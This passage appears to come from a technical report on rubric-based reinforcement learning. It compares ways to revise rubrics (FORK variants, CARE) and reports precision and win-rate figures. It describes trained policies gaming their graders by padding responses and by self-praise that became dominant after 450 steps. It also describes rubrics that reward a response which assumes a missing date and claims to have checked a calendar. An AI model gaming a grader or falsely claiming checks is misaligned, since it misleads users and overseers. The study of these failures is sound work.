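Developers can also revise the rubric as the policy changes. In the comparison by Ryu and colleagues, the method that added items at every step reached the highest coverage, but its responses stayed almost as long as those from the policy trained on the ordinary rubric. New items that reward content give the policy more to include. CARE, the method from the previous section, instead adds prohibitions and enforces them as vetoes. Neither study counted self-assessments.

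Another option is to look for faults before the main training run. For one variant of FORK, Ryu and colleagues first trained a policy on the ordinary rubric. A language model then compared its responses with those of the untrained model and wrote fixed precision criteria for each prompt. Training with these criteria gave a precision of 35.1, compared with 25.5 for the ordinary rubric and 53.2 for standard FORK. Writing new precision criteria at every step gave 39.3. A simpler variant, in which the judge was asked whether each sentence was correct and necessary, gave 47.7. Lists of observed faults helped less than a general question about every sentence, probably because the policy could still add text that the lists didn't cover.

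The win rate of the variant with fixed criteria went from 20.7% to 88.6% when the judge's prompt changed, so it's unclear how much worse its answers were. Against self-advocacy, the method is also limited because it can forbid only claims that appear in the first run. In the CHERRL experiments, self-praise became dominant only after more than 450 steps, so a short first run would have missed it.

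### Rubrics for questions without an answer

Items that require a specific statement cause a different problem when the available information doesn't support that statement. Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and a meeting, but doesn't give the meeting's date. A language model that writes the rubric might assume 17 May and include the item "states that the answer is 75 days". An honest response that says the date is missing fails this item, while a response that assumes the same date and claims to have checked the calendar passes.

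Removing the claim, warning the judge or having the judge repeat the count wouldn't correct this, because the rubric rewards the unsupported number. The rubric item has to require the response to identify the missing date and state any date it assumes. A developer can test a rubric generator by giving it questions with essential information removed, then using its rubrics to score two prepared responses to each question, one that points out the missing information and one that answers confidently. If the confident response scores higher, training will favor it even if the judge makes no mistakes.
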